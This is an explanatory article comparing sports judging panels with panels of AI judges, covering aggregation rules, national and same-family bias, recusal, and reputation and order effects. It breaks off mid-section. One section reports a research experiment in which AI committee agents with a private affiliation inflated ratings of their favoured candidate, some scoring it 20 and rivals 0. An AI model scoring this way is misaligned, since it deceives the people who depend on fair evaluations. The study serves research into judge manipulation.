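# Combining panels of AI judges so that they resist bias and manipulation

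## Judging panels in sport and in AI, and the rules that combine their scores

A judging panel is a group of judges who score the same performance, together with a rule that combines their scores into one result. Sports that can't be decided by a stopwatch or tape measure have used panels for about a century. AI researchers began using them in the 2020s, because much of what a language model writes can't be checked against a single right answer, and human graders are slow and expensive. In both fields, people hope that the faults of individual judges will cancel out. Whether they do depends on the kind of fault and on the rule used to combine the scores.

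### AI judges, reward models and reward heads

An AI judge is a language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of AI systems or people. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) distinguish three set-ups in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. The judge may rate a single answer using only the instructions in the prompt, rate an answer against a reference that contains the correct information, or compare two answers and pick the better one. Researchers often run such comparisons twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because the order alone can change the verdict.

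A reward model does a similar job, but it is trained for it rather than prompted. Typically, its developers collect pairs of responses, have people mark the better one in each pair, and train a network to predict those choices. The network then assigns a number to any new response. Some reward models give several numbers, such as one for helpfulness and another for correctness. Each comes from a reward head, a small scoring output attached to the shared network. Several heads on one network resemble a panel, except that they all use the same internal representation of the response.

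Scores from judges and reward models are mainly used to rank language models and to train them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares language models on four kinds of factual accuracy, using automated judges to score the responses. In training, an algorithm adjusts a model so that its responses earn higher scores. A fault in a judge puts some systems in the wrong place in a ranking, whereas in training it shapes what the new model learns to produce.

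### How two sports do it

Ski jumpers earn points for distance and style. Five judges each give a style mark from 0 to 20 (NBC Olympics). Under the rules of the international ski federation (FIS, 2024), a judge deducts up to 5 points for faults in flight, up to 5 for the landing and up to 7 for the outrun, the stretch where the jumper slows down. The style score is the sum of the three marks left after removing the highest and lowest. Its maximum is 60 points, the same number a jumper gets for reaching the hill's reference distance.

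The rules for judges matter as much as the formula that combines their marks. Judges must mark independently and may not carry any means of communication. The five marks appear at the same time, and the official results list gives each judge's name and country. At the Olympics and world championships, the judges must come from different national associations. FIS can reprimand a judge for unfair marking or suspend the judge's licence, but nobody can file a protest to have a style mark corrected.

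Figure skating scores a performance in parts. Three technical officials first identify each jump, spin or step sequence, which sets its base value, and they decide by majority if they disagree. Up to nine judges then grade the quality of each element from −5 to +5. They also grade composition, presentation and skating skills over the whole programme, on a scale that runs up to 10. The International Skating Union (ISU) drops the highest and lowest grades separately for each element and programme component and averages the rest, so a judge whose grade is dropped on the opening jump may well have their grade counted on the next element.

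### Random error and bias

Suppose that a ski jump deserves 18.0 and that the five judges give it 17.5, 18.0, 18.0, 18.5 and 18.5. The individual marks are off by 0.3 points on average, but their mean, 18.1, is off by only 0.1 because the low mark offsets part of the high ones. Errors like these, which vary from judge to judge and fall both above and below the true score, are called random errors.

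A bias is an error with a consistent direction. Suppose all five judges admire this jumper and each adds half a point. The marks become 18.0, 18.5, 18.5, 19.0 and 19.0, and the mean rises by the full half point to 18.6, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. The judges still agree with one another exactly as well as before, so agreement within a panel is no evidence that it is free of a common bias.

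In symbols, let judge $i$ give the mark $x_i = q + b + e_i$, where $q$ is the true quality, $b$ the bias that all the judges share and $e_i$ that judge's random error. The mean of $n$ judges is

$$\bar{x} = q + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i .$$

If the random errors are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Marks for the same jump typically vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, according to Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations*. If $\sigma$ is 0.3, the random error of the mean has a standard deviation of about 0.13 points with five judges and 0.10 with nine. The term $b$ does not depend on $n$. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) likewise say in *ROPOLL* that averaging is the best rule for AI panels when errors centre on the truth and very large ones are rare, but that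 adding judges does not remove bias from the average.

Averaging shrinks a bias that only one judge has. If one judge out of five scores a competitor half a point too high, the mean rises by only 0.1. A bias that all the judges share doesn't affect the ranking if it applies equally to every competitor, because raising every score by half a point leaves the order unchanged. A shared bias becomes a problem when the whole panel favours some competitors over others.

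### The basic rules

An aggregation rule is the formula that turns the panel's scores into one result. The table shows the common rules applied to the five marks, first as they stood and then with the shared half-point bias. The two voting rules need a pass mark, which is 18.0 here.

| Rule | How it works | Original marks | With shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the marks and divide by their number | 18.1 | 18.6 |
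| Median | Take the middle mark | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest, average the rest | 18.17 | 18.67 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest mark | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Majority vote | Pass if more than half the judges approve | Pass, 4 of 5 | Pass, 5 of 5 |
| Unanimity | Pass only if every judge approves | Fail | Pass |

(Ski jumping adds the three middle marks instead of averaging them, which gives 54.5 style points for the original set and comes to the same thing.)

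The shared bias raises the result of every numerical rule by exactly half a point. Trimming doesn't help, because it removes marks that stand apart from the others, and here none does. A vote can hide the bias's effect or magnify it. With a higher pass mark of 18.5, which this jump doesn't deserve, two of the five original judges approve, so the jump fails. With the shared bias, four approve and it passes.

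The voting rules are closely related to the numerical ones. With an odd number of judges, a majority passes an item exactly when the median score reaches the pass mark, and a unanimous panel passes it exactly when the minimum score does. Many AI panels have three members, and for them a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores, is the same as the median.

Requiring a unanimous vote makes sense when a wrong acceptance does much more harm than a wrong rejection. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested this rule on database queries written by AI models. They counted a query as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten databases. They formed every possible panel of one to six judges from six open models, and each panel accepted a query only if every member approved.

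Some single judges passed nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The best pairs and trios did slightly better. Panels of four or five passed few wrong queries but also rejected more of the correct ones, because each added judge can veto a query. Ullah and Serwadda prefer unanimity partly because judges who share a bias can form a majority. But they did not test majority voting on the same queries, so their results don't show how much unanimity improves on it.

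### The Panel of LLM Evaluators

The best-known panel of AI judges is the Panel of LLM (large language model) Evaluators, or PoLL, which Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere proposed in April 2024. The usual judge had been a single large model, most often OpenAI's GPT-4. That was expensive, and models had tended to rate their own outputs too highly. PoLL replaced the large judge with three smaller ones from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each scored every answer without seeing the others' scores.

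PoLL's aggregation rule depends on the task. Verga and colleagues took a vote for question answering, where judges marked each answer correct or incorrect. They averaged the scores for open-ended chat, because three judges scoring from 1 to 5 often produced no clear majority.

"Replacing Judges with Juries" claimed that its panel of AI judges agreed better with people than GPT-4 did, showed less favouritism and cost less than a seventh as much. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Measured against human annotators on three sets of questions, the panel scored higher than GPT-4 each time, by 0.763 to 0.627, 0.906 to 0.841 and 0.867 to 0.830. The panel's ranking of chat models was also closer than GPT-4's to the ranking based on human users' votes.

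Part of GPT-4's deficit on the first set came from its prompt. Adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725, which closed about 70 per cent of the gap. The panel's lead over its own best member was also small, at 0.014 on the first set and 0.004 on the second, and on the third Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. However, the best member was not the same model every time, so someone choosing a judge in advance would not have known which to pick. The safer reading seems to be that a panel protects against a bad choice of judge but doesn't necessarily beat a good one.

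The evidence on favouritism is consistent with a bias that only one judge on a panel has. On one question set, each model that also served as a judge got its most inflated score from itself. In a panel of judges from three developers, such a preference would affect only one score in three. Verga and colleagues compared each judge's scores with human scores across the models under test. On one dataset, the deviations had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. The researchers did not test mathematics or reasoning, and they left open how to choose a panel's members.

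### How recent benchmarks combine their judges

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which tests whether a model's long answers stick to a document in the prompt. Three judges from different developers (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) each label every response accurate or inaccurate. Each judge's score for a model is the percentage of responses it labels accurate. The model's factuality score is the unweighted mean of the three percentages, after a further check that counts evasive answers as inaccurate.

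Jacovi and colleagues also checked the judges against human labels. With the best prompt for each, the judges wrongly accepted 32, 45 and 56 per cent of the responses that people had marked as not grounded in the document, a mean of about 44 per cent. Averaging keeps the benchmark from depending on the most lenient judge alone, but it doesn't correct the leniency that all three share.

Benchmarks from 2026 combine judges' scores in different ways. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of AI agents that respond to computer break-ins, averages the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Its judges differed mainly in strictness, which affected all the tested models alike and so did not change their ranking. *CAREBench* (2026), on child safety, gives its three judges unequal weights. The weighted panel agreed better with human annotators than a plain average did, though both led to the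 same conclusions about how the models compare. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) has three judges mark short answers right or wrong and takes the majority verdict when they disagree, which happened for only 8 per cent of the English answers and 3 per cent of the Kiswahili ones.

A bigger panel is not always better. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising inside chatbot answers, pooled eight judges by majority vote. The pooled verdict matched only about half of the human labels, while a single small model trained on human preferences matched more.

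### How far the comparison with sport holds

The records of sports panels and AI panels are much alike. A ski jumping judge's country is public, and an AI judge's developer normally is too. Both kinds of judge score many performances, so researchers can estimate a judge's habits by comparing their marks with the rest of the panel's. The ISU has software that flags unusual marks for a commission to review, and *SecRespond* ran much the same comparison on its three judges. The rule for combining scores is usually public as well, so anyone with the individual scores can recompute the result under a different rule.

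AI judges can differ from sports judges in motive. In World Cup ski jumping, a national association picks its own judge for an event in which its athletes compete. An AI judge may have no stake in the result, and the threat of a suspended licence would not deter it. It can still be biased. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) lists preferences for whichever answer comes first, for longer answers and for outputs of the judge's own model family, none of which requires intent. Sport's deterrents therefore probably don't transfer to AI panels, but trimming and other operations on the scores might.

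Unlike sports judges, AI judges are not separate people. Five runs of one model are five samples from a single judge, so averaging them reduces the variation between runs but not the model's bias. Even models from different developers can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine of them provided about as much information as two independent judges.

AI panels are easier to study than sports panels in one respect, because a researcher can give an AI judge the same answer again with the author's name removed or the order of the answers reversed, and see whether the score changes. A ski jump happens only once, and the judges can't mark it again without knowing who jumped.

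## Favouring one's own: national bias and same-family preference

When a ski jumping judge gives a compatriot 19 out of 20, the mark may reflect favouritism or just a very good jump. Favouritism is the part of a score gap that quality doesn't explain. Researchers can't measure it directly because nobody knows exactly what a jump deserves, but they can compare the marks that different judges gave the same jump.

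### Comparing marks for the same performance

Suppose a Norwegian judge gives a Norwegian jumper 18.5 and the other four judges average 18.0. All five saw the same jump, so its quality can't account for the half-point difference. But the judge may be generous to all jumpers. If this judge also marks foreign jumpers 0.3 points above the rest of the panel on average, only the remaining 0.2 points count as favouritism.

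Statistical studies make this comparison for thousands of marks at once. The model that Braeunig (2025), in *Patriotic bias in sports judging*, applied to the 2022 Winter Olympics comes to this:

$$S_{jp} = Q_p + L_j + \beta\,C_{jp} + e_{jp}$$

Here $S_{jp}$ is judge $j$'s mark for performance $p$, $Q_p$ is the general level of the panel's marks for that performance, and $L_j$ is the judge's leniency. $C_{jp}$ is 1 if the judge and athlete come from the same country and 0 otherwise, and $e_{jp}$ is random error. The estimate of $\beta$ is the national bias.

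Snowboarding judges at those Games gave their compatriots an average of 52.4 points out of 100 and everyone else 50.2. When Braeunig compared marks for the same runs and allowed for leniency, the gap shrank from 2.2 points to 0.36. Most of the original gap was therefore not favouritism, and presumably arose because the countries that supply judges also send good snowboarders.

This method measures only the difference between the compatriot judge's marks and those of the rest of the panel, so it misses part of the athlete's advantage if the other judges also raise their marks, for example because of vote trading. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, therefore measured the compatriot effect in figure skating, the total advantage an athlete gains from having a judge of the same country on the panel, by comparing each skater's scores in rounds with and without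 such a judge.

Skaters might perform better in rounds where they have a compatriot judge, perhaps because the event is closer to home, so Zitzewitz controlled for events in the skater's own country and region. He also found a compatriot effect in the judges' subjective marks but not in the parts of the score that individual judges don't decide, such as the base value of the jumps and the deductions for falls. As a further check, he tested whether skaters did better with judges who shared an initial with them, and found that they did not.

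### How large national bias is

Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that judges in both skating and ski jumping scored their compatriots higher than other judges did. In skating, the gap was 0.45 within-performance standard deviations, a unit that measures the typical spread of the judges' marks for a single performance. In ski jumping that spread is about 0.3 points, so a bias of the same relative size would be worth 0.14 points. A gap of 0.45 standard deviations can be detected reliably from only 20 to 25 performances.

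When a skater had a compatriot on the panel, the compatriot's own mark accounted for only 25 to 30 per cent of the total rise in the skater's mean score. The rest came from the other judges, who also marked the skater higher. Each of them added about a third as much as the compatriot did, but there were many more of them. On a panel of eight, for example, if the compatriot adds three units and the other seven judges add one each, the others contribute seven of the ten units.

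*Nationalistic bias among international experts* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2022) examined only ski jumping, covering every World Cup, World Championship and Olympic competition from the 2010/11 season to 2016/17. Judges again scored their compatriots significantly higher, and the bias was larger among judges from more corrupt countries. Russian judges stood out most, giving compatriots 0.22 points more than the other judges gave for similar jumps, according to Science Norway. That is about 0.7 within-performance standard deviations. French, Czech and Polish judges also clearly favoured their compatriots.

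In ski jumping, the other judges don't seem to add to a colleague's national bias. Zitzewitz (2006) found that they compensated for it, while Krumer and colleagues found no significant change in their marks when a jumper had a compatriot on the panel. The effect of one judge's bias on the result therefore depends on how the others respond.

*National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviewed 68 publications. Heiniger and Mercier (2021) found national bias in artistic, aerobic and rhythmic gymnastics but not in acrobatic or trampoline gymnastics. Emerson, Seltzer and Lin (2009) found it in diving at the 2000 Olympics. Estimates of the bias in comparable units, mainly from skating, ski jumping and dressage, range from 13 to 50 per cent of the within-performance standard deviation, and Zitzewitz's skating figure is near the top of that range.

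The review also covers the reverse tactic of marking down a compatriot's closest rivals. Heiniger and Mercier found this in women's artistic gymnastics and rhythmic gymnastics, but it amounted to only 5 to 7 per cent of the same unit.

### Loyalty or shared taste

A judge may favour compatriots on purpose, or may honestly prefer a style that judge and athlete both learned at home. The threat of suspension can deter deliberate bias, but it probably does little about bias the judge doesn't notice.

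The best evidence of intent is that judges in Zitzewitz's 2006 study seemed to vary their bias with the stakes, the scrutiny an event received and how subjective the mark was, since an honest preference shouldn't depend on how closely judges are watched. The link between bias and corruption in ski jumping also suggests intent, although Heiniger and Mercier found no such link in gymnastics. The evidence on stakes is mixed too, as Braeunig lists seven studies in which the bias did not grow when more was at stake, for instance when a medal was within reach.

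Other findings fit shared taste better. Scholten, Schneemann and Deutscher, in *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias and Cultural Proximity Bias*, found that ski jumping judges also favour jumpers from culturally similar countries, whose medals don't count for the judge's own country. In figure skating at the 1980 Olympics, the marks of East and West German judges were correlated even though their governments were on opposite sides of the Cold War. Psychologists have found that people come to prefer what they have seen often, and a judge sees compatriots train and compete for years.

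Braeunig compared skating with snowboarding to test this second explanation. Skaters and their judges come up through national clubs and federations, while snowboarders and their judges belong to an international scene from early on. In 2022, skating judges raised their compatriots' marks by 0.12 standard deviations and snowboarding judges by 0.01. (This standard deviation covers all marks for all performances, so the figures aren't comparable with the 0.45 above.) But skating is also harder to score, and national federations nominate its judges, whereas the international ski federation appoints snowboarding judges. Skating judges therefore have a career reason to please their federation as well as a shared upbringing with their compatriots, and the comparison can't separate the two.

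Taste and self-interest probably both contribute to the bias. Taste doesn't easily explain why the bias varies with scrutiny, and self-interest doesn't easily explain why judges favour their cultural neighbours.

### AI judges and their own outputs

An AI judge can show self-preference, favouring text it wrote itself, or same-family preference, favouring text from other models of the same developer or model line. Benchmark organisers can avoid self-preference by never letting a model judge its own answers, but same-family preference remains a risk whenever the panel includes a model from the same family as one being judged.

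Both are hard to measure because good models tend to write good answers. If a strong model picks its own answer in 70 per cent of comparisons, it may be biased, or its answers may be better that often. Researchers call this confounding, meaning that two causes can produce the same figure. Snowboarding's raw gap of 2.2 points had the same problem.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference by comparing only answers of about equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 questions, and two separate judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than one step. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one by another model. The researchers took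 the share of cases in which a model chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline from comparisons that didn't include its answers. They left out any model that recognised the better answer in fewer than 80 per cent of clearly unequal pairs, since a model that guesses would look unbiased.

More capable models were often no less biased, and in some respects they were more biased. Asking judges to compare answers on one dimension at a time, rather than overall, reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average.

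The method depends on its two scoring judges, GPT-5 and Gemini. If both undervalue something that a third model does well, the method will treat that model's better answers as equal to the others, and the model's correct preference for them will look like bias. Human experts' groupings of equally good answers offer some reassurance, since they agreed with the automated method for 79.8 per cent of pairs in a deliberately difficult sample.

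### Separating family preference from quality

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) measured same-family preference without needing to know how good any answer was. The panel had one judge from each of four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The same families supplied the answers, but no judge scored its own answers. For each of 194 prompts, every judge compared all six possible pairs of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. If a judge picked different winners in the two orders, the pair counted as a tie.

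The researchers then calculated how much support each judge gave each family, where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Every comparison hands out exactly one point, so each judge's average support across the four families is 0.5. The support that judge $j$ gives family $c$ can therefore be written as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

where $b_c$ is the family's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support it gets from this judge in particular. The $b$ terms sum to zero over the four families, and the $\gamma$ terms sum to zero over each judge and over each family.

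Awuni and colleagues measured bias by comparing different judges' support for the same family's answers, much as one might compare several judges' marks for one ski jump. From the support of the family's own judge, they subtracted the average support of the other three judges. For family $f$, $b_f$ appears in every term and cancels, which leaves $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$. Subtracting one judge's average support for the other three families from its support for its own would instead give $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$. Because that result still includes $b_f$, a judge from a strong family would look biased even if it were fair.

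The table gives both calculations in percentage points. The corrected gaps come from unrounded figures.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Corrected gap | Uncorrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 6 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | 0 |

Qwen's and Yi's judges favour their own families equally. Without the correction, Qwen's judge looks by far the most biased and Yi's looks fair, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Across the four families, the uncorrected gap had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of a family's answers.

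The average corrected gap is 6.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. About 5 points come from the family's own judge, since a judge's support for its own family averaged 55.1 per cent rather than an even 50. The remaining 1.7 points or so come from the other three judges. They favour their own families too, and because each comparison has only one point to award, this reduces their support for every other family.

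Quality could still explain the gap if each judge is especially good at recognising what its own family does well. To check this, Awuni and colleagues had three researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. One researcher failed quality checks set in advance, so the study left out that person's verdicts. The other two agreed on 266 pairs. When the analysis took these human verdicts into account, the measured preference did not shrink. However, the two researchers agreed only moderately, so this check could have missed smaller differences in quality.

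Familiarity seems to explain much of the preference. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word), which shows how predictable a text is to a given judge. The judge gave tokens in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other answers. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61 per cent. As in the shared-taste explanation in sport, the judge need not intend to favour its own family. But this is a statistical association, and showing that predictability causes the preference would require varying predictability while keeping quality fixed.

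The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. Removing Qwen's judge reduced it from 6.7 to 3.7 points, and across 72 other ways of running the analysis it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1. The models date from 2024 and none is proprietary, so the figures may not apply to the judges that leading benchmarks now use.

### Evidence from checkable answers

Mathematics and programming allow a more direct test because the right answer is known. A judge's preference for its own solution does no harm if that solution is correct, but is a fault if it is wrong and the rejected one is right. Chen and colleagues (2025) used such tasks in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, and Awuni and colleagues cite their finding that some self-preference reflects answers that really are better.

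The two results don't conflict. Chen and colleagues show that a judge's raw preference for itself overstates its bias, which is also why the uncorrected gap was misleading for Qwen. Awuni and colleagues show that a preference remains after one correction for quality, but they tested only open-ended prompts. People need AI judges most for open-ended tasks, which have no answer key and leave more to the judge's taste. A judge that does well on mathematics may therefore still favour models from its own family when it grades essays.

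### A committee member with a favourite

The AI judges discussed so far had no reason to favour anyone. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested a committee in which one judge did. In this experiment, one of six in the paper, five AI agents rated four candidates for a grant, a job, a policy or a conference slot, marking each candidate from 0 to 20 on every criterion. One agent's private instructions gave it an affiliation with a particular candidate. The other four agents, smaller models from four developers, had no affiliation. All five rated the candidates privately, discussed them for two rounds and then rated them again.

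Six models took the affiliated role in turn, across 1,080 runs. The main measure was the gap between the affiliated agent's first, private rating of its favourite and its ratings of the comparison candidates.

In one run, the committee was choosing a keynote speaker. Claude Opus 4.7 was affiliated with the weakest candidate, a blogger with a large following and no record as a speaker. Claude gave the blogger 62 points out of 80 and the other three candidates 56, 57 and 49. The neutral agents gave the blogger between 18 and 34. Claude's instructions did not tell it to be unfair, but they said that its performance depended mainly on whether its candidate won. After the discussion, Claude raised its rating of the blogger to 67. At least two neutral agents also raised theirs, by 5 and 12 points, but the blogger still finished last.

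Zaman and colleagues varied three things:

- The agent's instructions ranged from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission.
- The incentive ranged from none to a statement that its performance depended on its candidate's success.
- The favourite ranged from a strong candidate to the weakest of the four.

When the instructions banned bias, all six models stayed within the 5 per cent limit that the researchers had set in advance. When the instructions permitted it, the bias at least doubled, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its favourite 20 on every criterion and comparable candidates 0. Its average gap was 19.7 out of a possible 20. The incentive had about half the effect of the instructions. The paper calls this incentive "binding", but it was only a sentence in the prompt, and no actual reward changed.

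The candidates' quality had the largest measured effect, nearly twice that of the instructions. This doesn't show that quality drives bias, because quality is again a confound. In the hardest cases, all three other candidates were better than the favourite, so even an honest agent's rating gap would be different from when its favourite was strong.

The experiment shows that a line in its prompt can make an AI judge take sides, whatever its model family. It also suggests that screening for honest judges will be difficult, because a model that behaved well as a salesman might not do so on a committee. Across five of the experiments, the models' rankings by how much they manipulated were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055.

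### Barring judges from scoring their own side

The most obvious remedy is recusal, where a judge doesn't score its own side. Acrobatic gymnastics finals go further and exclude judges from any country with an athlete in the event. Braeunig calls this highly effective but impractical for most international competitions, because so many nations take part. Larger panels make it harder still. Zitzewitz reports that when skating enlarged its panels after the 2002 Olympics, the share of skaters with a compatriot judge rose from 53 to 69 per cent.

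A milder rule keeps the judge on the panel and ignores only the marks for compatriots. But judges differ in strictness, so this rule can create a new unfairness. Suppose three AI judges from developers A, B and C score one model from each developer. The models are equally good and no judge is biased, but judge A is lenient and gives every model 80, judge B gives 70 and judge C gives 60. With all three judges, every model averages 70. If each judge's score for its own developer's model is ignored, model A loses its lenient judge and averages 65, while model B averages 70 and model C averages 75, a ten-point spread between equally good models.

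The remedy is to correct for each judge's strictness first, by measuring how far its scores are above or below the other judges' on answers from developers who have no judge on the panel. Strictness did not harm the ranking on SecRespond because it affected all the models alike. With recusal, it would affect them unequally, because not every judge would score every model.

The other drawback is that the panel loses judges. When two models are compared, the judges from both models' families have to step aside, which leaves two judges on a panel of four and only one on a panel of three. If the judges' random errors are independent, the error of the mean is 41 per cent larger with two judges than with four, and 73 per cent larger with one than with three. When judges score one model at a time, only one of them steps aside, and the error grows by 15 per cent for a panel of four and 22 per cent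 for a panel of three.

Whether that is a good trade depends on who is competing. The ranking stays fair without recusal if every contestant has one judge from its own family and all the judges favour their own equally, because each average score then rises by the same amount. Neither condition is safe to assume. The preferences that Awuni and colleagues measured ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and on a real leaderboard many contestants have no judge from their own family. If a judge adds 6.7 points to its own family's score, the average of three judges rises by 2.2 points, which would matter between close competitors and benefit only the families with a judge.

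Awuni and colleagues removed one family's judge from the whole panel but did not test recusal for each comparison. The removal changed between 2.2 and 13.4 per cent of the results, depending on the family. Some of those changes presumably corrected a bias, and others came only from having one judge fewer. They advise that no contestant's family should dominate the panel and that benchmarks should report how the results change with its composition. Recusal with a correction for strictness seems better where enough unrelated judges are available. With only three or four families, it may add more random error than the bias it removes.

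The bias varies too much to correct by subtracting its average from each judge's scores, although doing so would avoid losing judges. In sport it differs from judge to judge. For the four AI families it was 7.7 points on two sets of prompts and 3.9 on a third, so a correction estimated from the first two would be wrong for the third.

Recusal also requires knowing who is related to whom, and developers' names don't always show this. Awuni and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues (2025) in which judges favoured models that behave like them, regardless of who developed those models. A model trained on another developer's outputs might therefore be favoured by that developer's judges, despite having a different name. In the committee experiment, the affiliation appeared only in one agent's private instructions, so a rule based on developers' names would not detect it.

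## Reputation and order effects, which a whole panel can share

National bias and same-family preference differ from judge to judge, so averaging dilutes them and recusal can remove them. But reputation and order can shift every judge's scores in the same direction. Reputation bias is the part of a score that comes from a competitor's name, record or institution instead of the performance. Order bias is the part that comes from the competitor's place in the sequence or, when a judge compares two answers, from which one is shown first.

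All five ski jumping judges know who won last week and watch the jumpers in the same order. If every judge gives the champion an extra 0.3 points because of reputation, the champion gains an advantage over rivals that neither averaging nor trimming the marks removes.

The studies of national bias compared one judge's marks with the rest of the panel's, which can't reveal an error the whole panel makes. To detect such an error, researchers need cases where the name or the order varies but the quality doesn't. In sport, that means finding judges who don't know the athlete, or events that draw the starting order by lot. With AI judges, a researcher can simply put a different name on the same text.

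### Skaters the judges know

Findlay and Ste-Marie published an experiment on reputation in figure skating in 2004. *The name game*, the University of Ottawa thesis behind it, describes the design. Judges watched the short programmes of 14 female skaters, who were known to some judges but not to others. The judges gave marks as usual, but also identified each element and listed the deductions for errors, which separated what they saw from how highly they valued it.

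Skaters placed higher on average with judges who knew them (t = 2.43, p < 0.05), and got higher marks for both technical merit and artistic impression. Knowing the skater made no significant difference to the deductions or to how accurately judges recognised the elements. Reputation therefore seems to affect how judges value a performance more than what they notice in it, although an experiment with 14 skaters could easily miss a small effect on perception. Under today's skating rules, such a bias would probably enter more through the judges' grades than through the base values that the technical officials determine.

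Using field evidence, Waguespack and Salomon found that countries that persistently dominate a sport benefit from the subjectivity of its scoring, according to a summary in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*.

Skaters also gain a reputation during a competition that can influence the judges. The starting order of the second stage depends on the results of the first, so the judges can see from it who did well. Courty, in *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?*, studied this by comparing competitors just above and just below a cut-off, who should be about equally good (a regression discontinuity design). The judges relied on first-stage scores even though they had been instructed not to.

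The first-stage score already counts towards the final result, so a judge who uses it again in the second stage counts it twice. This is true even if the judge didn't see a landing clearly and reasonably guesses that a strong skater got it right. Courty concludes that the resulting rankings are biased and inefficient.

### Starting late, or after a good gymnast

Bruine de Bruin found in 2005 that later performers scored higher in the Eurovision Song Contest and in the World and European figure skating championships, and a larger study in 2006 confirmed the result for skating. *Reliability of Judging in DanceSport* reports that skaters who went later in the first round got better scores in both rounds. Slate (2012) points out that the leaders after the first round skate last in the second, so an early advantage can carry over.

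Judges may be cautious at the start. *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) describes how they avoid extreme marks early on, because a judge who gives the first skater top marks has no room left for a better one. On this account, an early start harms excellent performers and may even help poor ones, so no fixed correction for starting position would suit everyone.

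The simpler explanation for later performers' higher scores is that they are better. Gymnastics coaches send their best gymnast last, partly to exploit the order effect, as Unkelbach and Memmert note.

The same problem affects the best-known study of how one performance influences the mark for the next. In *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner (2006) examined gymnastics at the 2004 Olympics and found that scores were pulled towards the previous gymnast's, by up to 0.2 points according to Slate. But the gymnasts didn't compete in random order. If coaches order their gymnasts by ability, consecutive gymnasts will have similar scores even when the judges make no mistakes. Damisch and colleagues acknowledged this.

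Later studies have mostly not found the effect. Rotthoff (2015), in *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics*, found that scores rose through the competition but did not depend on the previous gymnast. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* reports the opposite effect at the 2012 and 2016 Games, where divers scored lower after a good dive and higher after a poor one.

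The strongest evidence comes from gymnastics finals, where the order is drawn by lot. *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2021) analysed 862 men's and 572 women's routines from 2009 to 2017. The previous gymnast had no effect on scores for either sex, and men gained no advantage from going later. Women gained 0.01 to 0.03 execution points for each later place, which in a final of eight gives the last gymnast an advantage of 0.07 to 0.21 points over the first.

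Differences of this size can decide a medal. In the balance beam final at the 2012 Olympics, Catalina Ponor and Aly Raisman tied for third, and Raisman took the bronze because her execution score was higher. Ponor had performed second and Raisman last.

The execution score is already a trimmed mean, so trimming did not remove the women's order effect. But the judges may not have caused it, because a gymnast who goes later knows what score she needs and may perform differently. Joustra and colleagues also suggest that scores in women's gymnastics depend more on the judges' taste because they include marks for artistry, but their data can't separate these explanations.

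Drawing lots gives every competitor the same chance of a good starting place but, as The Conversation notes, it doesn't remove the bias, because someone still has to go first.

### Prestige in AI peer review

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference that had accepted half of them. Nine language models reviewed each paper repeatedly. The text stayed the same, but the invented author's affiliation varied among eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones.

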